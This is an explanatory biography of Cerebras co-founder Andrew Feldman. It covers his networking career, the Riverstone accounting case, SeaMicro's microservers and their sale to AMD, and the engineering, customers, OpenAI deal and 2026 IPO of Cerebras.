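# Andrew Feldman: from SeaMicro and AMD to Cerebras Systems

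## Who is Andrew Feldman, and what did he do before founding a company?

Andrew Feldman is the American co-founder, chief executive and chairman of Cerebras Systems. The company, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes artificial intelligence (AI) processors, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in May 2026, and *CEO of $21 billion Cerebras says it’s minted 1,000 employees into millionaires* (Burleigh, 2026) described him as a billionaire that November. He already had a long record in computer hardware. He had taken part in selling three companies and taking another public, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026).

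Those companies all sold equipment for networks and data centers, which are buildings that house thousands of servers. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. Its processor is the chip that does the calculating. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, carries out whatever instructions a program gives it. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, started out as a chip for drawing images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many points at once. AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic, so the GPU has become the standard chip for AI and the main product of Nvidia, the company whose chips Cerebras compares with its own.

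Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They normally print many copies of a design on one wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and uses it as a single processor. Such chips do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training means feeding a model large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it makes fewer errors. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer each time somebody asks a question.

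### From Stanford into networking

Feldman trained in business and has no engineering degree. He earned a BA in economics and political science from Stanford University in 1991 and an MBA there in 1997. In between, he began a PhD in organizational behavior. He told the podcast host Alejandro Cremades in 2019 that he had expected to become a professor, but got as far as the qualifying exams and decided that a life of writing academic papers would not make him happy.

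Feldman came to networking through his housemates, who worked at Intel and wanted to start a company. They planned to build equipment for Gigabit Ethernet, a standard for moving a billion bits of data a second between computers on a local network. Feldman thought of networking as plumbing. He suggested some friends from business school to write the business plan, but they ended up writing one for a competitor. He then wrote the plan himself, partly as classwork, and joined the company, Yago Systems, as what he calls its first non-engineer.

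Riverstone Networks' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2001), a filing with the US securities regulator, confirms that Feldman was senior director of marketing and business development, an employee's title, from July 1997 to June 1998. According to The Wall Street Transcript, Yago had three founders, including Romulus Pereira and Piyush Patel.

Cabletron Systems, a networking company in New Hampshire, bought Yago in 1998. Feldman told Cremades in an interview that the price was $280 million. (The interview's introduction wrongly says that Yago bought Riverstone for that sum.) He moved to Cabletron after the sale and was its senior director for worldwide product marketing until March 2000. His duties included marketing through resellers, firms that buy equipment to sell it on. He did not much like the change from a start-up of 30 to 50 people to a company of thousands with internal politics.

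In 2000 Cabletron divided most of its business among four subsidiaries. One was Riverstone Networks, with Pereira as chief executive and Patel as chairman. Feldman became its vice president for corporate marketing and corporate development. Riverstone made routers and switches, which direct data through a network, for telephone and internet companies with citywide networks. Its selling point was that its hardware handled jobs such as billing and rationing bandwidth, which rival machines did in slower software.

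Riverstone went public in February 2001. Next TV's *Riverstone Debut Strong Despite Slump* reported that it sold 10 million shares at $12 each and closed its first day at $13.06, although telecom companies were already cutting spending on this kind of equipment.

Feldman left in 2003 for Force10 Networks, which built bigger and faster switches and routers, many of them for large clusters of computers. He was vice president for marketing and product management from August 2003 to December 2006. Accounts of the company's growth under him differ. He told Cremades that it went from no sales to a yearly rate of several hundred million dollars, while an older speaker's biography, MITCNC's *Andrew Feldman*, lists annual sales "in excess of $150 million." Dell later bought the company.

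In all four jobs, Feldman worked out what customers wanted and sold it to them, while other people designed the machines. Listening to large customers at Force10 gave him the starting point for SeaMicro, the server company he later founded. He recalled that by 2005 or 2006, Cisco and, to a lesser degree, Juniper had most of the networking market, and the biggest buyers had stopped worrying about their networks and started worrying about the electricity their data centers used.

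### The Riverstone case

In October 2006, while Feldman was still at Force10, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued him and five other former Riverstone employees. The suit concerned contingent sales, in which the buyer only has to pay if some condition is met.

A hypothetical example shows why such a sale matters to investors. A router maker has $9 million of firm sales in a quarter, and the stock market expects $10 million. In the last week, the company ships $1 million of routers to a reseller, which has to pay only for those it resells, so nobody owes the maker any money for them yet. If the maker books the $1 million immediately, it meets the forecast but overstates its revenue by 11%. Suppose the reseller sells $400,000 worth in the next quarter and returns the rest. The maker should then report $9 million for the first quarter and $400,000 from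 this deal in the second, and never count the other $600,000 as revenue.

The SEC (2006) alleged that Riverstone did this on a large scale from June 2001 through June 2002. It put the improper revenue at almost $30 million and the overstatement at 14.3% to 23.1% in each of four quarters. The conditions were in side agreements that Riverstone's outside auditors did not see. The worst quarter in the SEC's *Complaint* ended on September 1, 2001, with revenue overstated by $10.4 million. Many of the deals closed in the last two weeks of a quarter, when Riverstone was struggling to reach its revenue target.

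The SEC attributed two deals to Feldman. It alleged that in August 2001 he approached World Wide Technology, a Missouri reseller, about a $2.8 million order, and agreed by e-mail that the reseller could exchange the goods and wait to pay until it had resold them. He told Pereira and the chief financial officer, Robert Stanton, about the payment term beforehand, and Pereira approved it. Four days before the quarter ended, the order arrived with a note that mentioned the conditions. Feldman allegedly asked the reseller to remove the note and offered to put the terms in a side agreement instead. According to the SEC, without this sale Riverstone would have missed Wall Street's forecast for the quarter and failed to make a profit.

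The second deal followed in November 2001. Vnetek Communications, a New Hampshire reseller, sent a $2 million order on ordinary 30-day terms, but Feldman allegedly signed a side agreement that let Vnetek return everything and pay only after resale. Riverstone booked $1.5 million from the order.

By the SEC's account, Feldman did not hide the terms from his superiors. When Riverstone's head of credit found out about the World Wide Technology deal through a collection call, he confirmed the condition to her and to the vice president of finance. The SEC accused him of arranging the paperwork so that the auditors would not learn of the condition, knowing that Riverstone could not book the revenue if they did. His two deals made up roughly $4.3 million of the $29.6 million in the complaint. The SEC listed thirteen other customers whose contingent sales Riverstone had booked improperly, and tied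 all of them to the head of sales, John Kern, and none to Feldman. It did allege that Feldman knew of the wider practice of asking customers for "clean" orders, and that he gained at least $998,499 from selling Riverstone stock during the period.

In 2007 the SEC filed an 82-page amended complaint that lowered the $30 million figure to $19.1 million, according to NH Business Review's *SEC fills in details of Riverstone charges*. The new complaint dropped some deals but kept the World Wide Technology sale. It described the remaining deals in much more detail and included e-mails that were most damaging to Kern. Feldman's settlement refers to the amended complaint, so $19.1 million is the better figure for what the SEC was alleging when the case ended, though the SEC's press release gives $30 million.

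Riverstone's own correction was far larger than either. In August 2003 it announced that it had overstated revenue for its 2002 fiscal year by as much as $85.5 million. The SEC never attributed all of that amount to the six defendants. The company later went bankrupt, and Lucent Technologies bought what was left.

The criminal case ended first. Federal prosecutors charged Feldman and Kern with a single count each. NH Business Review reported at the time that lawyers familiar with the process took this for a plea bargain. In 2007 Feldman pleaded guilty to circumventing the accounting controls of a public company, a felony. These controls are internal checks meant to keep a company's books in line with its actual deals, and circumventing them is a crime only when done knowingly. In December 2007, the month after he became chief executive of SeaMicro, the court sentenced him to three years of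 probation and a $5,000 fine.

The civil suit ended in March 2008 with a settlement in which Feldman neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations. He accepted a permanent injunction against violating the securities laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Relief Against Andrew D. Feldman* (2008) also required him to give up $289,507 in profits and pay $106,589 in interest, a total of $396,096. That is less than a third of the stock gains the SEC had first attributed to him, before interest. Because the settlement was negotiated, its amount does not show which estimate was right.

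The SEC (2008) announced at the same time that Pereira, Stanton and Kern were barred from serving as officers or directors of a public company for five years. Its release lists no bar and no civil penalty for Feldman, and the SEC had not sought a bar against him in its original complaint. A five-year bar imposed then would have expired in 2013, long before Cerebras sold shares to the public.

Feldman has admitted to one count of knowingly circumventing accounting controls, a narrow but serious offense. He has not admitted to securities fraud, which the SEC alleged in its civil suit. When Cerebras first tried to go public, The Information, a technology news site, wrote that he had been convicted of an "accounting fraud felony." That wording fits the SEC's allegations better than the count he pleaded guilty to.

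Investors who read the full documents could learn all of this. A prospectus is the document a company must give investors when it offers them shares, and the one Cerebras (2026) issued on May 13, 2026 has a section on Feldman's legal history. That section covers the civil suit and the guilty plea, including the amounts, and states that both arose from the same alleged facts. Feldman's biography a few pages earlier refers readers to the section. The biography on the company's investor website, Cerebras' *Andrew Feldman*, repeats the job dates from the prospectus almost word for word but omits that reference. A shorter company profile, also titled *Andrew Feldman*, credits him with taking Riverstone from its beginnings through its stock market listing and does not mention the case either.

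A public account of the case in Feldman's own words is hard to find. In a 2019 interview with Cremades, he discussed his years at Riverstone but did not mention it. Asked what he had learned from taking a company public, he spoke of the regulatory burden and said that "the amount of controls required are very different." He said he left in 2003 because he wanted to be back at a smaller company.

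## What did SeaMicro build, and what became of it at AMD?

In 2007 Feldman started SeaMicro with Gary Lauterbach to build servers that used less electricity. Some accounts name Anil Rao as a third founder. Feldman, who came from networking, was chief executive, and SeaMicro was the first company he ran. Lauterbach, the chief technology officer, had designed chips at Sun Microsystems and at AMD, which later bought SeaMicro. According to *SeaMicro Announces SM10000 Server with 512 Atom CPUs and Low Power Consumption* (Shimpi, 2010), Lauterbach had apparently been one of five chief architects of AMD's Bulldozer processor core.

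Feldman had earlier been an entrepreneur in residence at two venture capital firms, Crosslink Capital and US Venture Partners, according to a profile in Electronic Design. Crosslink later invested in SeaMicro, as did Draper Fisher Jurvetson and Khosla Ventures. Roush reported in Xconomy, a technology news site, that the company had raised about $60 million in total.

The US Department of Energy added a $9.3 million grant in 2010, which SeaMicro had to match with $10.7 million of venture capital. SeaMicro's final report to the department, *Recovery Act* (Fetter, Lauterbach and colleagues, 2012), credits the grant with creating more than 50 jobs and getting a product to customers months early. The company had about 80 employees by February 2012.

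### Many small chips in one box

Chip makers had long competed on how fast a processor could solve one hard problem, but the servers behind a website mostly answer millions of small, separate requests, such as a search, a page of news or somebody's e-mail. In ServerWatch's *SeaMicro Launches an Atom-Powered Cloud Computing Server*, Feldman said of serving web pages that "your calculator can do that." A large processor can handle these requests, but it spends power on circuitry that such simple work hardly uses. One example is the circuitry for branch prediction, in which the processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early.

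Intel, the leading maker of server processors, already sold a chip that suited the job better. It had designed this chip, the Atom, for handheld devices and the smallest laptops. SeaMicro estimated that such a chip ran a single task half as fast as a big server processor but used a sixth of the power, so it did three times as much work per watt.

Putting Atoms into otherwise ordinary servers would have done less work per watt, because the processor accounts for only about a third of a server's power. Fetter and colleagues illustrate this with a "magical" processor that does half the work of a normal one and uses no electricity. A server with that processor would do half the work for two-thirds of the power, which is 25% less work per watt. A real Atom does use some power, so the loss is about 31%.

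SeaMicro therefore had to shrink everything around the processor. An ordinary server has its own network connections, disk controller, fans and power supply, although it almost never works alone. SeaMicro designed a custom chip that imitated disks and network ports, so that each Atom could run standard software as if it had its own. Hundreds of Atoms shared the real disks and ports, which sat elsewhere in the box. Each server needed only a processor, a few supporting chips and some memory, on a piece of circuit board the size of a credit card. The industry calls a small server packed in with many others a microserver.

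An internal network, called a fabric, connected the servers to each other and to the shared parts. Its layout, which SeaMicro took from supercomputers, was a three-dimensional torus, a cube of 8 by 8 by 8 points in which every row loops back from its end to its start. Each point had six links, so data could take another route if one failed. Each hop between points took eight microseconds, according to Shimpi. That was fast enough for disks and network traffic but too slow for sharing memory, so each Atom could use only the 2 gigabytes beside it. Management software kept some servers busy with requests while the others went into deep sleep.

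SeaMicro put the fabric's capacity at 1.28 terabits (160 gigabytes) a second, and The Register's *AMD plots an end run round Intel with SeaMicro's 'Freedom'* (2012) gives the same figure. Burt (2015), in *AMD Sheds SeaMicro Microserver Business*, gave it as 1.28 terabytes, which is eight times too high.

The first machine, the SM10000, came out in June 2010 at $139,000 without disks, or about $270 per server. It held 512 single-core Atom processors and a terabyte of memory in a box 17.5 inches tall, with room for 64 disks. It also replaced the network switch at the top of a normal rack.

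To measure the savings, SeaMicro had one of its Atom servers and a Dell R410, a common server with two large Intel Xeon processors, send out the same 16-kilobyte file as often as they could for ten minutes. The Atom server handled 1,963 requests a second on 4.88 watts, and the Dell handled 9,791 on 180 watts. But the Dell's processors were only 30% busy, apparently because its two network connections limited it. SeaMicro therefore estimated how many Dells would match a full SM10000 if extra network cards let them use their idle capacity. It made one estimate assuming that each added card brought its full benefit, and another assuming a benefit of about 60%.

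| | SM10000 | Dells, full benefit from added cards | Dells, partial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 512 | 31 | 51 |
| Requests per second | 1,005,056 | 1,005,056 | 1,005,056 |
| Power (watts) | 2,499 | 8,449 | 13,581 |
| Height (units of 1.75 inches) | 10 | 34 | 54 |

By these estimates the SM10000 used between 18% and 30% of the Dells' power, and SeaMicro advertised "one quarter." The method favored the Dells in one way, because at their measured speed it would have taken about 103 of them to match the SM10000. But SeaMicro also multiplied the result for one Atom server by 512, and sending a million 16-kilobyte files a second takes about 130 gigabits per second. The tested machine's 64 one-gigabit ports can send less than half of that, so a buyer would have needed the optional ten-gigabit ports to get near the advertised performance on this task.

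Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran its own tests before buying and found that the SM10000 used less than a fifth as much power per request as its existing Hewlett-Packard (HP) servers and took up less than a quarter of the space. These results are better evidence than the Dell estimate because they come from a customer with real traffic, although SeaMicro published the account. The dating site eHarmony reported 74% lower costs, but it had previously rented computers by the hour, so much of that saving may have come from owning rather than renting.

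Shimpi thought the product was very well suited to one niche, companies with many servers that were mostly idle. It officially supported only Linux, and its memory could not correct errors and was limited to 2 gigabytes per server. He also pointed out that running many virtual servers on each large processor was a cheaper way to keep it busy. In January 2012 SeaMicro launched a model that used the same fabric with 64 Xeons, which were larger chips, abandoning the idea that small processors were enough.

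### Why AMD bought it

On February 29, 2012, AMD (2012) announced that it would buy SeaMicro for about $334 million, including $281 million in cash. By the time the deal closed on March 23, the cash part had grown to $293 million. The rest was AMD stock and options for SeaMicro's staff. The price was more than five times what SeaMicro had raised from investors.

AMD's $334 million is the best figure to use for the price, although Feldman's biographies give higher ones, $357 million on the Cerebras website and $355 million in a speaker biography for an O'Reilly conference. SeaMicro's own cash probably explains most of the difference. AMD's closing announcement, which TechPowerUp's *AMD Completes Acquisition of SeaMicro* (2012) reproduces, describes the $334 million as "net of cash assumed," and AMD (2012) put that cash at $19 million in a quarterly report. Together they make $353 million,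 which leaves $2 million to $4 million unexplained. The quarterly report also gives a lower figure, $312 million, which leaves out the part of the stock awards that employees had not earned before the sale.

AMD bought SeaMicro more for its technology and prospects than for its existing business. SeaMicro had built just over 100 systems by March 2012, some of them for laboratories and trials. At the 2010 list price, 100 systems would have brought in about $14 million. In its accounts, AMD valued SeaMicro's finished technology at $86 million and its customer relationships at $4 million. It recorded $230 million as goodwill, the part of the price it could not assign to particular assets. AMD attributed the goodwill mainly to SeaMicro's staff and the benefits of combining the companies.

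Those benefits concerned AMD's competition with Intel. The Register argued that AMD could never catch up with Intel's manufacturing, which was one or two generations ahead and let Intel fit ever more functions onto each chip. A better way of connecting processors gave AMD another way to compete. AMD expected cloud data centers, which rent out computing over the internet, to be the fastest-growing part of the server market. "We are clearly skating to where the puck is going," its chief executive, Rory Read, said in CRN's *AMD To Acquire SeaMicro, Eyes Low-Power Server Market*.

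The purchase also took a partner away from Intel, whose chips were in every SeaMicro machine. Intel had once packaged a special version of the Atom for SeaMicro, according to Forrester's *AMD Acquires SeaMicro*. Four weeks before the sale, at the launch of the Xeon model, an Intel executive praised SeaMicro's engineering. After the sale, another Intel executive, Diane Bryant, said SeaMicro had offered its fabric to Intel too: "We were not impressed, and we declined." Burt (2012) reported both remarks in *Intel Dismisses AMD Acquisition of SeaMicro Deal*. Bryant had an obvious reason to play down a rival's purchase, but Intel did turn down the fabric.

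Some analysts immediately saw a problem with AMD owning a company that competed with HP and Dell, which bought AMD's processors and made their own low-power servers. J.Gold Associates raised this in CRN's *AMD-SeaMicro Deal* and doubted that low-margin server hardware would ever be profitable for AMD. Read's answer, in Channel Futures' *The AMD-SeaMicro Cloud Server Deal*, was "We will not compete with our customers." Forrester's analyst at first expected AMD to supply designs that other companies could build, which would have avoided the conflict. He later added a note to his article saying he seemed to have been wrong.

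### Feldman's two years at AMD

AMD turned SeaMicro into a unit called Data Center Server Solutions and made Feldman its general manager and a corporate vice president. He did not run AMD's server processors at first. In June 2012, AMD gave that job to Suresh Gopalakrishnan (AMD, 2012), who, like Feldman, had worked for Riverstone and Cabletron. Both men reported to Lisa Su, then a senior vice president.

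By June 2014 Feldman also ran the server processor unit, according to AIwire's *AMD Reorganizes, SeaMicro Founder Takes A Break*. AMD still described Gopalakrishnan as general manager of the server business that January, so Feldman either replaced him in the spring or had become his superior.

The added post made Feldman responsible for AMD's plan to sell server chips based on designs from ARM, a British company whose technology is in most smartphones. Until then, AMD's Opteron server chips had used x86, the same instruction family as Intel's. In a May 2013 interview with the chip news site SemiAccurate, he argued that ARM chips cost less to develop and that this would help AMD recover in the server market. In January 2014, AMD (2014) presented its first ARM server chip, the Opteron A1100, code-named Seattle, with four or eight cores. Feldman and Gopalakrishnan briefed the press. AMD planned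 to send out samples that quarter, but more than a year later it was still sampling the chip and expected large shipments only in the second half of 2015.

SeaMicro released one new server under AMD, the SM15000, as DatacenterDynamics noted when the business closed. Customers could order it with AMD Opteron or Intel Xeon processors. SeaMicro's largest deal was with Verizon, which announced in October 2013 that it was building its new public cloud on the SM15000.

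Feldman left in June 2014, the same week that AMD (2014) announced it was merging its microserver, server processor, embedded and custom chip businesses into one group. Su, newly promoted to chief operating officer, ran the group temporarily. Feldman said the timing was a coincidence and called the SeaMicro group "stronger than ever." "After seven years of chasing the dragon, I am taking a break," he told AIwire, adding that he owed his family some time and would think about another start-up in the new year.

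### Why AMD closed it

Ten months later, on April 16, 2015, AMD (2015) left the microserver business "effective immediately." It took a $75 million charge, mostly to write off technology and other assets it had bought with SeaMicro. AMD kept the rights to the fabric, and its finance chief, Devinder Kumar, said the technology was available if the company needed it. But the Seattle chip had ordinary Ethernet ports and no connection for the fabric.

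Su, who had become chief executive by then, blamed demand. She said microservers "have not developed as we had thought a few years ago," according to Burt. In 2012 Intel had forecast that microservers would make up about 10% of the server market by 2015 (Shimpi, 2012, *AMD Executes on Promise of Agility, Intends to Acquire SeaMicro for $334M*). But some of the largest buyers still wanted small servers. In the spring of 2015 Facebook showed its own microserver design, built around a low-power Intel chip.

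According to The Next Platform, a data center news site, SeaMicro's fabric could not link servers beyond a single box, which put off cloud companies that run many thousands of servers. These companies may also have disliked depending on one supplier's proprietary network technology when they could adapt standard Ethernet themselves. This evidence supports Su's explanation for machines like SeaMicro's more than for microservers in general.

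The conflict with customers was at least as damaging. HP was selling its own dense servers, called Moonshot, and AMD wanted its chips in those too. The Next Platform reported that SeaMicro's machines sold best with Intel's Xeons inside, so AMD was annoying its own processor customers to sell servers that often contained Intel chips. Su did not say this outright, but she said that AMD's core skill was in processors and that it would serve the market with those.

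AMD's finances help explain the timing. In the first quarter of 2015 its revenue fell 26% from a year earlier to $1.03 billion, and it lost $180 million. It owed $2.27 billion and had $906 million in cash and securities. AMD therefore had to choose where to spend its research money, and it chose server processors. Better results might have kept SeaMicro open longer, but they would not have removed the conflict with HP and Dell or extended the fabric past one box.

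Feldman had no part in the decision to close the business, and the slump in PC sales behind much of AMD's loss was outside his control. AMD's decline in servers had also begun long before he arrived, when a bug delayed an important Opteron chip in 2007. But he was chief executive when SeaMicro designed a fabric that did not extend beyond a single box, and when it sold itself to AMD, whose customers were SeaMicro's competitors. In AMD's announcement, he said he looked forward to working with those customers. He then ran the business for more than two of its three years at AMD, and in that time it launched one new server and won one very large customer. The claim that the group was "stronger than ever" when he left is hard to check because AMD reported SeaMicro's results only as part of a much larger division.

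## How did Feldman and his colleagues build Cerebras?

After leaving AMD, Feldman founded Cerebras with four former SeaMicro colleagues. As at SeaMicro, he ran the company while engineers designed the product. Gary Lauterbach, SeaMicro's co-founder, was again chief technology officer. Sean Lie led the hardware design and later succeeded Lauterbach. Michael James handled software architecture, and Jean-Philippe Fricker designed the system around the chip.

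Cerebras gives its founding year as 2015, when the five began working on the idea. Feldman officially became chief executive in April 2016. A month later the company raised its first $27 million, in a round led by the venture capital firms Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse Ventures.

In a letter at the front of Cerebras's prospectus, the founders say the company was built on two bets. The first was that AI would need its own kind of chip, as personal computers, graphics and mobile phones had. The second was that they would have to design that chip from scratch rather than adapt an existing one. "Both bets were contrarian. And both turned out to be right," they write. The second claim is debatable, because Nvidia came to dominate the AI chip market with an adapted graphics chip.

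The founders call AI a "communication-bound problem," meaning that processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips, so they wanted to keep as much of the work as possible on one chip. SeaMicro's fabric had run into the same limit. Cerebras built the fabric into the chip itself and made the chip as large as a wafer allows.

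### Why manufacturers cut wafers up

Every wafer has microscopic defects, and one in the wrong place can ruin a chip. A manufacturer that cuts the wafer into dozens of chips can throw away the bad ones and sell the rest. If the whole wafer is one chip, any defect could make all of it worthless.

If defects fall at random, a chip's chance of having none shrinks exponentially with its area. The chance is e^(−D × A), where D is the average number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area in square centimeters. Suppose D is 0.1. Nvidia's B200 chip covers about 8 square centimeters, so about 45% of such chips would have no defects. Cerebras's processor covers 462 square centimeters, so it would have 46 defects on average, and its chance of having none would be about one in a hundred billion billion.

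Earlier attempts at wafer-scale integration, which means using a whole wafer as one processor, failed. The best known was by Trilogy Systems, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl started in 1980 and which raised more than $200 million. Trilogy put spare copies of circuits on its wafers to make up for defects, but could not get the wafers to work reliably and gave up on them in 1984. Cerebras exaggerates when it calls wafer-scale integration a 75-year-old problem, since the first integrated circuit dates from 1958.

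Cerebras also relied on spare parts, but much smaller ones. Its current processor, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores, each a processor of about a twentieth of a square millimeter. If each of the 46 defects in the example disabled one core, the chip would lose about one core in 20,000. The design includes extra cores and connections, and the fabric sends data around the broken ones, as SeaMicro's did.

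The cores also had to communicate across the whole wafer. Chip factories print a wafer one rectangle at a time and leave narrow strips between the rectangles, where a saw normally cuts them into separate chips. Cerebras worked with its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, to run wires across those strips, joining 84 identical rectangles into one processor.

Getting the finished wafer to work inside a machine took longer than dealing with defects, which had been the obvious objection. A normal chip sits on a circuit board that brings in power and data from around it, but circuit boards typically expand more than silicon as they warm up. With typical materials and a temperature rise of 60 degrees Celsius, a board would grow about 0.16 millimeters more than a wafer processor 215 millimeters wide, enough to break connections or crack the silicon. Across an ordinary large chip, the difference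 is only about 0.02 millimeters.

Cerebras put a flexible connecting layer between the wafer and the board to absorb the movement. Current enters through the face of the wafer, because it would lose too much voltage traveling from the edges to the middle. The system draws about 25 kilowatts, and a water-cooled metal plate on the other side of the wafer carries off the heat. To fasten everything without cracking the wafer, the company had to invent a machine that drives 40 screws at once.

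"We failed for a long time," the founders write. Cerebras was spending about $8 million a month during this period, and it spent about $200 million in all on the packaging problem. Investors kept funding the company. In November 2018 they put in $88 million, in a round that valued Cerebras at more than $1 billion before it had a product. It had a working system in July 2019.

### A chip with few buyers

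Cerebras announced its first Wafer-Scale Engine, the WSE-1, in August 2019, with 400,000 cores, 1.2 trillion transistors and 18 gigabytes of memory. The WSE-2 followed in 2021. In March 2024, Cerebras launched the WSE-3, which has 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of memory, and said it was twice as fast as the WSE-2 for the same power and price.

Most of the early customers were laboratories and drug companies, among them Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca. Some had problems that suited the chip very well. In 2024, researchers from Cerebras and several US national laboratories used a WSE-2 to simulate the movements of 800,000 atoms much faster than was possible on Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. But few organizations needed to do that, and the founders admit in their letter that their machines "struggled to find a home."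 Cerebras's revenue in 2022 was only $24.6 million, although investors had put in $720 million by the end of 2021.

They blame the timing, and say the market caught up once ChatGPT had made AI popular and people wanted quick answers. That is partly right, but Cerebras had also been selling the chip for a different job. When it launched the WSE-3, it described the chip as "purpose built for training" the largest AI models. Five months later, in August 2024, it opened an inference service, which let customers use its machines without buying one. Inference is now its main business.

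Outside experts also took time to be persuaded. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) wrote in *Cerebras*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that until about six months earlier they had seen technical weaknesses in the design despite its bold innovations. They credited the company's improved fortunes to demand for fast inference and a large contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### Dependence on Abu Dhabi

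After its sales to laboratories and before its sales to OpenAI, Cerebras got most of its money from the United Arab Emirates. In July 2023, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay about $100 million for the first of up to nine supercomputers. Cerebras's revenue rose to $78.7 million in 2023 and $290.3 million in 2024. G42 provided 87% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2024.

In 2025 Cerebras's revenue reached $510.0 million. G42's share fell to 24%, but another 62% came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. In 2023 Cerebras, the university and a G42 subsidiary had released Jais, an Arabic language model. Cerebras therefore still got 86% of its revenue from two connected customers.

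Cerebras reported a profit of $237.8 million for 2025, largely because of an accounting gain on an old obligation to issue shares. Sales grew by 76% that year, but without that gain and the cost of paying employees in stock, the company lost $75.7 million, compared with $21.8 million in 2024.

G42 also complicated Feldman's first attempt to take the company public. Cerebras announced in the summer of 2024 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, and it filed publicly that September. G42 had agreed to buy Cerebras shares as well as computers, which led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign investments for security risks. American officials had worried about G42's past ties to China.

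Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, when it had just raised $1.1 billion privately and no longer needed the stock market's money immediately. The research firm Sacra, in *OpenAI's side chip*, attributes the withdrawal to regulatory scrutiny and the company's dependence on G42. But the committee's review alone cannot explain it, because Cerebras had announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared the investment.

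Cerebras got a higher price for its shares by waiting to go public. Private investors paid $36.23 a share in September 2025, and public investors paid about five times as much the following May.

### The OpenAI agreement

The main reason for that increase was OpenAI. In January 2026 it agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras in stages through 2028. The industry measures large purchases by the electricity the machines use. Each Cerebras system uses 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would run at most 30,000 of them, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included. Cerebras houses and operates the machines for OpenAI, so it has to find the buildings and power.

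Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) valued the deal at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. Four months later, Cerebras's prospectus valued the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion. The company's own figure is the better one to use, and is about 39 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI and Cerebras also agreed to design future models and future Cerebras hardware to fit each other.

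In return, Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for 33.4 million Cerebras shares. OpenAI earns the warrants as it buys computing capacity. At the public offering price, those shares would be worth $6.2 billion, minus what OpenAI pays for them, so the agreement works partly like a discount. It also temporarily bars Cerebras from selling to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals and potentially a very large customer.

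Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, followed in March with a preliminary but binding agreement to install Cerebras systems in its own data centers. Feldman could now show investors that Cerebras's future no longer depended on Abu Dhabi, although it now relied heavily on OpenAI.

### Going public

Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each and began trading on May 14, 2026. The sale brought in $5.55 billion, or $5.42 billion after the banks' fees. The company later reported a total of $6.4 billion in its first-quarter results (Cerebras, 2026). The banks' option to buy another 4.5 million shares at the offer price would account for the difference.

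The shares rose 68% on the first day but did not stay at that price. The table shows what investors paid or could have paid at different times.

| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Private sale of $85 million in shares | $14.66 |
| September 2025 | Private sale of $1.1 billion | $36.23 |
| Early 2026 | Private sale of $1.0 billion | $89.01 |
| May 13, 2026 | Public offering | $185.00 |
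| May 14, 2026 | Highest price on the first day of trading | $386.34 |
| November 30, 2026 | Market close | about $100 |
| December 4, 2026 | Market close | $105.36 |

People who bought in the public offering had lost 43% by December 4, while those who bought privately at the start of the year were still up 18%.

The new shareholders have almost no say in how the company is run. Their Class A shares carry one vote each, while the Class B shares of earlier owners carry 20, so Class B holders had about 99.2% of the votes after the offering. The founders share that control with investment firms. If the 30 million new shares were the only Class A shares, there were about 186 million Class B shares. Feldman owned about 10.1 million shares, and Benchmark, Foundation Capital, Eclipse and Alpha Wave each owned more. A Class B share loses its extra votes when its owner converts it to Class A, so the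 founders' influence will grow if the investment firms convert and sell while the founders keep their shares.

### Growth and late deliveries

In its first results as a public company, Cerebras reported that first-quarter revenue had nearly doubled, but its shares fell 10% because a shortage of data center space was cutting into profit margins, according to Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*. The shortage's effect on margins continued to trouble investors for the rest of the year.

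Cerebras's third-quarter revenue was $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Sales of cloud computing and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cerebras increasingly rents out its machines instead of selling them, so it needs more buildings and must pay for equipment long before customers have paid to use it.

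The company prefers to cite "core" revenue, which was $230.9 million, up 70%. This figure adds back the cost of the warrants it gives customers, $36.4 million in the quarter, and excludes money that only passes through its accounts. The warrants are a cost to other shareholders because each new share reduces their stake in the company, so the lower official figure is a better measure of what Cerebras earned from its customers.

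The official loss was 67 cents a share, while analysts had expected 14 cents. Wheatley (2026) warns in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the official loss includes $155.1 million in stock pay. By the company's own measure, which excludes such costs, its operating loss was 14% of revenue, much better than the roughly 24% it had forecast. In August, Cerebras (2026) had forecast core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for the year. It now raised that forecast to $940 million to $960 million.

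Feldman announced Microsoft as a new customer the same day and said he expected revenue from it to begin in the first quarter of 2027. The company gave few other details. Signed orders waiting for delivery rose only from $25 billion to $26 billion between August and the end of September, and much of that total comes from OpenAI. The Microsoft agreement came after the quarter ended, so those figures don't reflect its size.

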